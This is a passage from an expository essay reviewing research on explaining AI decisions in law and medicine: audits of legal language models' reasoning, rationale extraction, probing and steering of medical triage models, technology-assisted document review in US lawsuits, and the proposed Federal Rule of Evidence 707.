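By this standard, the models did much better than they would have by reacting indiscriminately when only one side had committed a crime, but hardly better when they had to distinguish between two offenders. This comparison seems more useful than the overall figure of "over half", which depends partly on how many irrelevant or forbidden phrases each case contains. For some of the case studies, the researchers inserted such phrases.

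### What a perfect match proves

Chen and colleagues prove that the AND-OR model reproduces the language model's score on all 1,024 versions of a case, and they present this as mathematical support for its faithfulness. The proof is correct but offers weak support, because the AND-OR model has about 2,000 adjustable effects and only 1,024 scores to match, so it would fit random numbers equally well. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same method, found that the match held on several models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and calls this strong empirical evidence. But if the comparison includes every effect, any model would pass.

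The claim that a few effects account for most of the change in the score is more informative, because it could be false. In the punch case, SaulLM's 50 largest effects had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The large effects therefore total 3.9 and the small ones about 10, though the small ones may mostly cancel out. The reliable share leaves out effects below a threshold, so it describes only the most prominent effects, not everything that moved the score.

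### Is a masked case still a fair case?

To mask a phrase, the researchers replace the numbers that represent it inside the model with placeholder values trained to keep the list of effects short. The model has never seen such input. Chen and colleagues reply that masking is common practice in explainable AI. It is, but Shapley calculations also rely on unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

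The problem is most serious for the AND effects of single phrases. The effect of "death" comes from comparing a version with all ten phrases masked to one with only "death" visible. The second version mentions two defendants and a death but contains almost nothing about what Andy did. A careful lawyer guessing Andy's crime from it would also become less confident in "assault", so some of the −1.04 could be a sensible reaction to an incomplete text.

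This can lower a reader's reliable share even if the reader handles the full text perfectly. Suppose the reader's score for "assault" rises by 1.0 because of "slightly injured" and falls by 0.5 because of "death". When both phrases are visible, it rises by another 0.5, because Andy's part in the events is then clear. On the full text, the death makes no difference, since the total is 1.0 with or without it. But both effects that include "death" count as unsound, so the reliable share is only 1.0/2.0, or 50%.

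Even so, SaulLM probably relied on the wrong facts. The combined effects that Chen and colleagues publish for the axe case are much smaller than 1.04, so little seems to offset "death" on the full text. A more convincing test would keep the text whole, so that masking couldn't explain the result. A tester could rewrite the case so that Bob runs away and Charlie survives, then ask about Andy again. If the score for "assault" changes a lot, Bob's acts influenced the charge against Andy.

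### Is the rule too strict?

Lawyers could also dispute some of the labels. In an example from the paper, Andy stabs Bob to death "during a conflict", and the annotators treat that phrase as irrelevant to the murder charge because it isn't the direct reason for the charge. But in many common-law countries, a killing in a sudden quarrel can be manslaughter, so a good lawyer would pay attention to the conflict.

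The axe case raises a similar question because its description begins with Andy and Bob deceiving Charlie together. If they also attacked Charlie together, Bob's blow could count against Andy in many legal systems. Three of the 16 annotators marked "hit" as relevant and one marked "death", but the majority vote removed this disagreement from the results. Chen and colleagues chose simple, uncontroversial cases, which limits the problem but also means the audit reveals little about cases in which lawyers disagree.

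In other respects the rule is too lenient, because it counts an AND effect that combines a relevant phrase with an irrelevant one as fully reliable, however much the irrelevant phrase contributes. The robbery case illustrates the problem.

### A judge, a programmer and a robbery

Andy is walking home late at night when two men with a knife rob him. The researchers asked what crime the two men had committed, and changed only Andy's occupation. SaulLM's answer depended on it:

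| Victim's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Reliable share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 82.6% |
| Police officer | Robbery | 84.2% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | 84.0% |

The shares describe the score for "Robbery", even where the model gave the other answer. They are almost the same in every row. The share is higher for the volunteer's case, which the model got wrong, than for the judge's case, which it got right. A high reliable share is therefore not evidence that a verdict is correct or unbiased.

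One reason is the lenient part of the rule. The joint effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed from judge to volunteer. Chen and colleagues cite this drop as part of the bias, yet their own formula counts the effect as reliable. It does so because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and the annotators marked the occupation as irrelevant, not forbidden.

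The change of verdict is nevertheless the strongest evidence in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the AND-OR model. The victim's occupation is legally irrelevant, and changing it leaves the text grammatical and complete, yet the answer changes. Anyone who can query a model can run this test, even on closed models. It is less clear how common the problem is. BAI-Law answered "Robbery" for all five occupations. In another of the paper's examples, changing a thief's occupation changed SaulLM's answer from "Larceny" to "Theft", which may only be a change of wording.

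### An explanation of outputs

Chen and colleagues call their method a mechanistic explanation and its results the model's inference patterns. In the terms used here, the method explains outputs but doesn't make the model interpretable, because it records how the score responds to masking without examining the components that produce the score. SaulLM might fail to track who did what, or it might track this correctly and still be influenced by the word "shovel". Both mechanisms could produce the same 1,024 scores. Telling them apart would require examining the model's internal computation, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

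The paper also argues that the preference for simple effects challenges the assumption that language models can reason in long chains. The evidence for this is thin. In the case studies, the prompt limited the model to naming the charge in one word, so it could not write out any reasoning first. The four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The strongest current models are far more capable and may separate Andy from Bob without difficulty, but outsiders can't use this method to find out because it requires access to the numbers inside the model.

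### When experts read the extracted reasons

Lawyers in the audit only labelled the phrases of a case, whereas Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a lawyer judge a model's explanations in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a test set with roughly equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

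Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the labels that defined a right answer. Earlier data sets labelled a case "no violation" even if the court had rejected the application without examining its merits, or had awarded the applicant something. A model could match those labels without predicting anything about human rights. When Namazov and colleagues took such cases out of one widely used data set, they removed 79% of its "no violation" examples.

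Two methods, MaRC and ISR, were then used to extract rationales, the pieces of text that supposedly explain a prediction. MaRC searches for a small set of connected words that is enough to produce the prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores the words in seven ways and keeps the snippets that change the prediction most when masked.

One test of faithfulness measures how much of the classifier's confidence a rationale preserves. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident on the full text and 50% confident when everything is masked. If the rationale alone brings its confidence to 80%, it recovers 30 of the 40 lost points, for a score of 0.75. On average, MaRC scored 0.61, ISR 0.28 and randomly chosen words 0.25. MaRC also came first on the reverse test, which removes the rationale and measures the loss of confidence. But ISR did better than MaRC when the researchers removed the highest-scoring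 words from the data and retrained the classifier, so the automatic tests give conflicting results on which method is more faithful.

For the human evaluation, the team selected ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. Expert A read the facts without the court's conclusion and marked the passages that supported a violation. Expert B then saw only the extracts from Expert A and both methods, and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one occurred.

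ISR's extracts failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". In *Malayevy v. Russia*, an eviction case, ISR produced 25 snippets that Expert B described as random words. MaRC's extracts were longer in total than Expert A's (5,183 word fragments, compared with 3,959), so length wasn't the problem. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or other continuous passages that told the story in order.

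Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier predicts violations on grounds very different from a lawyer's. That may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the classifier's reasons were bad or the excerpts misrepresented them. If the classifier relied on a sensible sentence about an eviction and ISR extracted only the middle five words, Expert B would see nonsense. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a reader's opinion of an explanation doesn't test its faithfulness. The MaRC result is more worrying than ISR's because MaRC's extracts preserved much of the classifier's confidence and still usually failed to convince a lawyer.

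The study is also small: one expert judged ten cases. The researchers write that the expert work alone cost thousands of euros, and they tried three language models as cheaper substitutes for Expert B. The best agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71.

### Written analyses by newer models

Current models can write a full legal analysis instead of broken snippets. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict the outcomes of 30 recent human rights cases on freedom of expression and give its reasoning, which people and language models then assessed. Assessing the reasoning as well as the prediction can reveal when a correct prediction comes with a poor argument, though 30 cases are too few to show how often that happens.

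*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, sorts the weaknesses of written answers into categories. In one set of 6,959 answers, it counts 992 as long but shallow and only 18 as reaching the correct outcome with a weak application of the law to the facts. These counts describe only the written argument, which may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so the low second count doesn't establish that right verdicts on wrong grounds are rare. A tester could learn more by changing a fact in the case, such as who has the shovel, and checking whether both the verdict and the argument change.

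## Medical triage models that detect a danger inside and fail to report it

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains the information needed for the right one. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for this problem in medical triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. They then tried to correct the answers by changing the models' internal states, with little success.

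The test used 400 short messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 that described a hazard such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of those described a hazard. Three physicians labelled every message. Each model wrote a free-text reply, and a program counted the hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

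Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms. Its maker, Guide Labs, calls it the first inherently interpretable language model.

### Reading the internal state with a probe

At each of its 28 layers, Qwen represents every word or word fragment as a list of 3,584 numbers. Basu and colleagues averaged these lists over each message and trained a linear probe on the result. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that gives each number a weight and adds everything up:

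P(hazard) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the averaged list, *w* contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to the physicians' labels and tested the probe on messages they had left out of the fitting. At the best layer, its AUROC (the same measure as the home loan model's AUC) was 98.2%, meaning it scored a random hazardous message above a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

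Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. However, a probe shows only that information is present in the model. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't trace how the model arrives at its answer.

### Four attempts at correction

The researchers tried to make the models act on this information by steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it writes. The simplest way is to add a vector *v* to the state *h*:

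*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. Basu and colleagues calculated *v* by subtracting Qwen's average state on the hazards it had missed from its average state on those it had detected. They tried this separately at layers 22 and 23.

The other two attempts changed units with a recognisable meaning. In Steerling, the researchers overwrote the scores of 20 concepts related to the hazard. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's numbers into features like those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at the level typical of detected hazards.

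| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 relevant concepts, switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts, switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
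| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written messages. On those messages, changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and both caused more errors than they corrected. Of all the concept scores, 99.92% were below 0.01, so the model apparently made little use of the concepts that are supposed to make it interpretable.

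In the sparse autoencoder, 3,695 features were significantly linked to hazards, but fixing the top 20 changed nothing. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder was also crude. They trained it on only 400 messages, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, a far larger share than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A result of exactly zero could also mean that the intervention never took effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) guarded against this in similar experiments by first confirming that the same procedure could change how a model refuses requests.

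The vector at layer 23 did best, with a net gain of 15 detected hazards at strength 10. This is probably more than noise, since a random vector at strength 5 made detection worse. But Qwen still missed 76% of the hazards it had missed without steering, and the researchers tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they had used to compute it. They also don't report how steering affected the harmless messages. If it made Qwen flag more messages overall, 15 new false alarms, or 6% of the harmless messages, would leave the total number of errors unchanged.

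### Is the gap really 53 points?

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour, which they calculate by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). Sensitivity is the share of hazards that a system flags, so it depends on the system's threshold for flagging. AUROC measures only whether hazards rank above harmless messages, regardless of the threshold.

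Suppose a system scores five messages and flags those above 0.5:

| Message | Hazard? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen lips after a new tablet | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| Severe headache in late pregnancy | Yes | 0.45 | No |
| Toddler swallowed some pills | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| Request for a refill | No | 0.30 | No |
| Change of address | No | 0.10 | No |

The hazard scores higher than the harmless message in all six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 100%. The system flags only one of the three hazards, so its sensitivity is 33%. By the paper's method, this system has a 67-point gap between what it detects internally and what it reports, even though both figures come from the same five scores. Lowering the flagging threshold to 0.35 would close the gap.

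A fair comparison of the probe and Qwen's replies uses the same measure for both. The probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly, while Qwen's replies classified 70% correctly (65 hazards and 216 harmless messages out of 400), a gap of 26 points. Qwen's yes-or-no answers have an AUROC of 65%, the average of its sensitivity and its success rate on harmless messages, and on this measure the gap is 33 points. A better comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as Qwen did, then compare how many hazards each caught, but Basu and colleagues don't report that figure.

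Part of the remaining gap comes from the program that searched the replies. The prompt told Qwen that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural reply was to contact "the patient's" provider. The program's list contained "contact your provider". When the researchers used a better list, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105, or 73%. About half of the hazards that they had been trying to fix by steering were therefore ones that Qwen had already reported in other words. (For Steerling, the better list added 11 detections and 7 false alarms.)

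Basu and colleagues note that the original list treated steered and unsteered replies alike. The list could still have distorted the results, because a steering vector that only changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider" would have counted as fixing a missed hazard. Of the 144 hazards, 21 concerned privacy, where urgent medical care may not be the right advice, so a sensible reply could count as a miss under either list.

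### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because the researchers fitted it to the physicians' labels, while Qwen received only a general instruction to look for clinical hazards. A probe can use anything in the internal state that correlates with the labels, including the source of the message. A classifier that recognised the physician's writing style and labelled every message in that style a hazard would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 83%, and would beat Qwen's 70% without any medical knowledge.

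The source can't explain all of the probe's accuracy. Even if all its ranking errors fell within the physician-written half, it would have ranked about 93% of the pairs there correctly. But its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, where Qwen has barely begun to process the text, so the probe may have relied largely on individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for this: assign random labels to words and see whether a probe can learn those just as well.

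A probe can also find real, relevant information that the model doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny language models to close brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but erasing this information from the models trained on harder strings didn't reduce accuracy. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

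They located the crucial step by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a corrupted string and pasted in states from its run on the correct string. States from before the second layer's attention step restored none of the answers, and states from after it restored all of them. (Basu and colleagues call their layer 22 experiment activation patching too, but it added an average vector and didn't copy a state.)

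Even when a model uses the information, the weights that detect it best may be poor for steering. Suppose one internal number averages 10 higher for hazards and has a variance of 100, while another averages 1 higher and has a variance of 1. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe weights each number by its difference in averages divided by its variance, which gives 0.1 and 1. Steering with those weights mainly changes the second number, but the model's reply may depend on the first.

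Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment in three open models were also the best for steering. They differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between average activations with and without the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that steering a model along a direction that perfectly separated real from invented names made it fabricate more. Basu and colleagues used a difference between averages, so a mismatch between detection and steering directions is probably not the main reason for their poor results.

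### Multiple choice and the last step

Basu and colleagues let the models answer in free text because of evidence that multiple-choice tests distort triage results. A study in *Nature Medicine* had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study required the product to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now).

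Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked inside three open models for the source of this format effect. They gave each model the patient's message from 60 cases, with and without the four options at the end. Adding the options lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised Gemma 3 12B's from 71.7% to 81.7%. Qwen3-8B also did slightly better with them, though the difference could be due to chance. Many cases had two acceptable answers, so always choosing C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) would have scored 63%.

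Probes on the text of the case separated emergencies from other cases with AUROCs between 95% and 100% under both formats. The formats had to agree because these models process text from left to right and the options come after the case. The models' activity just before they answer is more informative. At that point, the features that the researchers had identified as medical were inactive, and in the two Gemma models, features tied to the options accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the choice of letter.

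Probes for urgency also did worse at that point, falling to chance on Qwen3-8B. They did about as badly there in free text, so this drop alone can't explain the difference between formats. It also doesn't prove that the model had lost the information, since Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some internal states in image models changed the answer, even though probes could read little from those states.

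The best evidence that Gemma 3 4B goes wrong at the last step comes from changing which letter labels each answer option. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried every other possible order of the letters, keeping the patient details and the wording of the options the same. Accuracy rose to 69.8%, nearly the free-text level. In the original order, the model often chose B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when the right answer was C. For the other two models, shuffling the letters changed accuracy by less than three points, so letter order doesn't explain their results.

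Free-text answers also have a last step, in which someone must turn the prose into a label. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models the four emergency cases behind the 51.6% figure. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original multiple-choice prompt. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the models underestimated it in 50% of prose answers and 21% of single-letter answers.

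All the prose misses were counted as C instead of D. For a suspected diabetic emergency, a typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The two language models that labelled the answers classified this as C, "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two of these answers rated both as safe. The researchers caution that the models generate a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may also have changed. In an earlier version of their paper, they attributed the misses to the format rather than the models' capability, but they have since narrowed that claim.

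### A diagnosis without a reliable repair

Looking inside the models helped researchers see where a fault might be but gave them no reliable way to fix it. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues intervened on the features and directions that distinguished the two formats, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. Liu tried 29 ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, and none reliably improved its accuracy. In the runs Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers but did more harm than good. A small trained network that adjusted the internal state more flexibly raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points and required no knowledge of its internals.

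The most effective repairs changed parts that anyone can read. A longer list of phrases recovered 40 of Qwen's detections, and reordering the options recovered 15 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 4B. Retraining might fix faults that steering can't, but Basu and colleagues didn't test this.

These researchers examined the internal states of small, open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may behave differently. There is some evidence of a related problem in frontier models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items on cancer cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision omitted it. That comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether their internal states contained information missing from the text.

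Probes may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for guiding repairs to a model. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. Liu tested a similar idea, using a probe to estimate whether each exam answer was correct. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. A hospital could use such a probe without understanding why it works, but would have to measure the probe's error rate on its own patients. A probe fitted to 400 messages may have learned to recognise one physician's writing.

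## Document review in lawsuits, accepted on measured error rates

US courts have accepted software that sorts documents in lawsuits since 2012 on the basis of its measured error rate, just as a hospital might rely on a probe. In the stage before trial called discovery, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the dispute. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and paying lawyers to read them all could cost more than the case is worth.

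### A pipeline of lawyers and software

Technology-assisted review (TAR), also known as predictive coding, has four steps:

1. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
2. A classifier learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. The lawyers set a cut-off. They produce the documents above it, which means handing them to the other side, after removing confidential legal advice. They discard the rest.
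4. The lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. Practitioners call this an elusion test.

Butler Snow's *2012 A Document Review Odyssey* (2012) describes a version in which a senior attorney labels a small "seed set" at the start. Many newer systems keep retraining while the lawyers review documents in ranked order.

A lawyer who labels a document can give a reason for the label, but a classifier supplies only a score. Some classifiers add up a weight for each word, but as with linear regression, the weights would mean little to the other side. A classification counts as correct if a lawyer who reads the document agrees with the result.

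### What the software had to beat

A search's recall is the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and its precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied keyword searches of about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%. They had trouble guessing the words other people had used. Some documents about an accident, for example, called it an "incident" or a "situation".

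Reading every document is also unreliable. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared human reviewers with two technology-assisted teams on five search tasks from a 2009 research competition. The technology-assisted teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, while the human reviewers averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision. On average, people on the technology-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the documents.

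The advantage is clearer in precision than in recall, because the human reviewers had higher recall on two of the five tasks. Grossman and Cormack also picked two of the competition's strongest teams, one of which Cormack had worked on. The study therefore shows what good technology-assisted review can do, but not what a typical vendor achieves.

### What judges asked for

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, five women sued the advertising group Publicis for sex discrimination, and the two sides disagreed about how to search three million emails (Patterson Belknap, *Courts Open Door to Computer-Assisted Document Review*, 2012). Magistrate Judge Peck (2012) approved computer-assisted review "in appropriate cases", the first US judicial opinion to do so. According to Orrick's *Federal Court Approves for First Time Computer-Assisted Document Review* (2012), the court described keyword searches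 and manual review as sometimes "over-inclusive", "quite costly" and "not very effective".

Peck required lawyers to design an appropriate process with quality control testing, but he did not require them to explain the classifier. In an article quoted in the opinion, he had written that the science inside a vendor's "black box" might matter less than whether the software achieved "reasonably high recall and high precision". Publicis's side had to be open about the process, and it agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it used for training, including irrelevant ones. It had also proposed reviewing only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, but Peck rejected that limit because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower.

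The protocol included an elusion test on 2,399 discarded documents, the sample size needed for a margin of error of at most two percentage points. That is imprecise for a collection of nearly three million. If 1% of the sample were relevant, the margin would be about 0.4 points, or 12,000 emails in either direction.

In March 2015, in a dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, Peck wrote that courts will now let a party use TAR if it wants to. He added that judges shouldn't hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, since that would discourage parties from using it. He did not decide how much of the training set a party must disclose, but noted that the other side could instead rely on recall estimates, samples of discarded documents and gaps in what it received. In July, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, Peck (2015) appointed Maura Grossman, the co-author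 of the 2011 study, to oversee TAR issues in the case.

In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a plaintiff asked Peck to make the city use TAR instead of keywords. Peck thought TAR was generally the better tool but refused, because the party that has the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them. The search must be reasonable and proportionate to the case, but it need not be the best available.

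### Working out recall

Suppose a group of tenants sues a property company for unlawfully keeping deposits. The company has 100,000 emails. It produces 12,000 of them, and 9,000 of these are relevant, so precision is 75%. Its lawyers then read a random sample of 1,500 from the other 88,000 and find 15 relevant emails, or 1%. That implies about 880 missed emails:

recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 880) ≈ 91%

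The share of relevant emails in the sample may differ from the true share by chance. With 15 relevant emails in 1,500, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%. At that confidence level, the company missed between 490 and 1,450 relevant emails, and recall is between 86% and 95%. A sample four times as large with the same share of relevant emails would narrow the range for recall to between 89% and 93%.

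The 1% alone does not measure how many of the relevant emails the company found. If the company had produced only 300 relevant emails, the same sample result would mean it had found 300 of about 1,180, a recall of 25%. A party that reports only the share of relevant documents in its discarded pile can make a bad search look good, especially if few documents were relevant.

### What the 91% leaves out

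The company's lawyers decided what "relevant" meant. Suppose they counted only emails that mention deductions from deposits. The tenants would also want 2,000 emails about renovation budgets, because these suggest the company was paying for new carpets with deposits. If only 200 of these were among the 12,000, recall under the tenants' definition would be 9,200 out of 11,880, or 77%. The elusion test can't detect the lower recall, because the lawyers who read the sample use the company's definition.

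Reviewers can also make mistakes. If the sample contained 25 relevant emails and a reviewer overlooked 10 of them, the company would report an estimated recall of 91% instead of 86%.

Recall also counts every document equally. An email in which a manager writes "send the lists late, nobody checks" counts as much as an invitation to a meeting about deposits. If ten such damaging emails were in the discarded pile, a sample of 1,500 would have only a 16% chance of including any of them. Such emails may also be more likely than others to be discarded, because people who know they are doing something wrong often write vaguely, and a classifier trained on ordinary emails about deposits may score vague ones low.

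A better protocol can deal with part of this. In 2018, Grossman, the special master in the price-fixing case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, issued a validation protocol under which an expert labelled a mixed sample of produced and discarded documents without knowing which were which. Blind labelling makes it harder to be lenient about missed documents. The two sides then had to consider what kind of documents the search had missed as well as how many. But the expert still worked for the party producing the documents.

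### Language models as reviewers

In newer review tools, a language model replaces the classifier. Relativity, a large vendor, has sold one since 2024. A lawyer describes in ordinary words what counts as relevant. The model then reads each document and returns a label, a short rationale and the passages it relies on.

These rationales seem better than a bare score because they help a lawyer check a label quickly, but the lawyer can't tell from the text whether they reflect how the model chose the label. A model's account can be accurate, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated method for a square root matched its internal computation. The law firm Debevoise therefore goes too far in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) when it writes that a language model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate".

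The elusion test works the same way as before because it doesn't depend on how the software chose the documents, but lawyers need a fresh sample for it. They typically try several versions of the instructions on a test set and keep the best, whose score on that set overstates its recall. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 80% and make independent mistakes. On a test set with 50 relevant documents, the best of them will probably score around 90%. Real versions would tend to miss the same documents, so the overstatement would usually be smaller. Lawyers also have to test again if the vendor replaces the model halfway through the review.

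*Da Silva Moore* and *Rio Tinto* concerned classifiers trained on lawyers' labels, so they don't strictly settle what a party must disclose about a language model. The model's written instructions are the closest equivalent of a seed set and are much easier to read. If the tenants saw an instruction to look for "deductions from deposits", they could object before the search began that it left out the budgets.

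### When the software's conclusion is itself the evidence

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that the classifier had to satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Peck replied that the rule protects juries from unreliable experts and doesn't govern how lawyers search for documents. A jury sees the emails but isn't told how the classifier scored them.

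Sometimes, however, a party wants the jury to hear what the software concluded, for example that a face on a video matches the defendant's. An expert who relies on such software must show under Rule 702 that it is reliable. The requirement is less clear when the witness is a police officer who only ran the software. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to address such cases.

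The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 when given by a witness. A court could admit it "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)", as quoted by the news service Law360. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee had approved publication by eight votes to one, with the Justice Department dissenting. The rule seems unlikely to extend to AI-assisted discovery tools unless somebody offers such a tool's output as evidence, though Proskauer thinks it would.

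### Objections to Rule 707

The proposal had two public hearings in January 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that May that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term includes technologies that aren't AI, and that the rule could encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The fear is that parties will take a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to omit the expert. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

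LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* disagrees, arguing that without the rule parties could use AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. A few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI develops, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence without experts is already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted the rule to set its own standards. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) argued that readers shouldn't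 have to adapt Rule 702's language about human experts to machines.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. His article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. A police officer then couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies that hearsay law also has well-developed exceptions for deciding which statements to admit anyway.

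### The revised draft and its status

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and repeats Rule 702's standards. The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party will "ordinarily" need an expert to show this, but the court may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances".

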